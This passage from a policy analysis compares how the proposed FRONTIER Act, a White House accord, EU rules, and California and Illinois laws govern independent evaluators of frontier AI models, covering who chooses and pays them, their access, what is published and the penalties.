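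- If the evaluator finds an imminent catastrophic risk, it must alert the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours. The Secretary could then suspend the model.
- The government can order an extra assessment to reproduce earlier findings, which resembles the back-checks in Gujarat.

The bill gives evaluators limited say over what the public sees of their work. The developer publishes the report, and only government officials can ask for a review of the redactions. METR can already complain publicly if it thinks Anthropic has redacted too much, but the bill does not give evaluators that right. The bill also exempts the full report from freedom of information requests, so journalists could not obtain it that way.

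The licensing rules could also affect what evaluators conclude. With narrow exceptions, nobody could sue a licensed evaluator over a catastrophe caused by a model it had assessed. But the evaluator would lose its license if a model it had verified turned out not to be safe enough, unless it had identified the problem and recommended an adequate fix. It would therefore be safest for the evaluator to recommend many fixes. This would help offset the influence of wanting to be hired again, though a long list of defensive recommendations could hide the few that matter. The UK AI Security Institute's early assessment was that the science was too young for evaluators to certify any system as safe, so it would be hard for them to make the judgments their licenses depend on.

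The bill would require evaluators to show that they are independent of the AI industry before they get a license. But AI companies would choose their evaluators and, unless regulations required otherwise, would probably pay them. An evaluator that got most of its income from three or four developers would be hard to call independent. The bill leaves this problem to rules on conflicts of interest and has Congress's watchdog, the Government Accountability Office, report on it every year.

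A future administration could also delay the second level of review without repealing anything. The duty to hire a licensed evaluator begins a year after the government licenses the first one with capacity to do the work. The bill gives officials 180 days to write the licensing rules but sets no deadline for granting a license.

### A bill that is still changing

As introduced, the FRONTIER Act would have barred states from imposing new duties on developers in three areas, including third-party audits. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office named the Illinois law as one of the bill's targets. On November 19, Trahan released a revised summary that would let states keep laws more protective than the federal one. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026), the bill's new text had not appeared by November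 29. Illinois's audits might not count as more protective, since the federal penalties are larger and the federal review goes deeper.

Saxena (2026) reported in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that Jay Obernolte, one of the sponsors, had hoped for a hearing in November and a possible floor vote in December. If the bill does not pass before the current Congress ends in early January, a member will have to reintroduce it. Democrats will then control both chambers, and Ted Lieu, who joins their House leadership, is drafting his own bill on AI testing and auditing, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026).

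### The White House accord

On September 29, 2026, Trump and executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a one-page "White House Accord on Super Intelligence." Each company promised internal safety controls, an internal team to check them, an "independent external auditor or evaluator" and a board committee to oversee the results. National Law Review's *Trump's AI Accord* points out that the accord has no penalties, no supervising agency and no technical standards for the auditors.

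Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, objects that the accord does not define independence, specify who is qualified or explain how to handle conflicts of interest. Two companies could therefore keep the same promise with very different assessments. She runs a firm that sells accredited AI assurance, so stricter qualifications might bring her business, but anyone can confirm the omissions by reading the accord. OpenAI has already tied its November agreements, including the one with Goodfire, to the accord.

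The accord's board committee is a more useful idea. It receives the evaluators' reports, which makes them harder for managers to ignore. But unlike the audit committees that Sarbanes-Oxley requires, it is not responsible for choosing the evaluators.

### The rules compared

| Rule | Who must be assessed | Who chooses and pays | Guaranteed access | What becomes public | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
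| EU Code of Practice | Signatories' most powerful models, with two exceptions | Developer chooses | Adequate access, information and time | A summary, where necessary | None under the Code itself |
| Commission's power under the AI Act | Any general-purpose model it decides to evaluate | Commission | The model, including source code | Nothing required | 3% of turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
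| California SB 813 | Nobody | Developer, if it wants an assessment | None | No assessment required | Evaluator can lose its designation |
| Illinois SB 315 (audits from 2028) | Frontier developers with revenue above $500 million | Developer hires the auditor | Set by the law | Summary of the audit | $1 million, then $3 million |
| FRONTIER Act, annual audit (proposed) | Large developers | Developer chooses and may pay | All reasonably necessary records, staff and systems | Summary and redacted report | $1 million a day |
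| FRONTIER Act, licensed evaluator (proposed) | Very large developers | Developer chooses from licensed evaluators | The same, with any limits described in the report | Summary and redacted report | $1 million a day |
| White House accord | The six signatories, by their own promise | Company | None | Nothing required | None |

The maximum fines differ more than they appear to. If a developer with annual revenue of $5 billion refused to cooperate for 90 days, Illinois could fine it up to $1 million for a first violation, or 0.02% of its revenue. The FRONTIER Act's daily penalties could total $90 million (1.8%), and the Commission could fine it up to $150 million (3%). A company racing to release a model might treat the Illinois fine as a minor expense.

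### Which questions the rules answer

These rules address access better than the other four questions about independence. The Commission and the FRONTIER Act would both penalize refusals to grant access, and Illinois law also gives auditors access. Donor funding could not give METR this legal backing.

Governments and laws do less to ensure that assessments are published. Illinois and the FRONTIER Act would make companies publish something every year, so outsiders would notice if a report were missing. Under California's law and the accord, an assessment can stay entirely private.

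California and the FRONTIER Act are no stricter about payment than evaluators' own rules, which already ban fees that depend on the result. California's criteria give some attention to staff ties. The FRONTIER Act gives them more, and would require auditors to list the people involved and disclose their conflicts of interest.

Only the Commission takes the choice of evaluator away from the developer. The FRONTIER Act would limit the choice to licensed organizations, and its provision for extra assessments might let the government name a second evaluator. A developer that disliked its evaluator's last report could still hire a different licensed organization.
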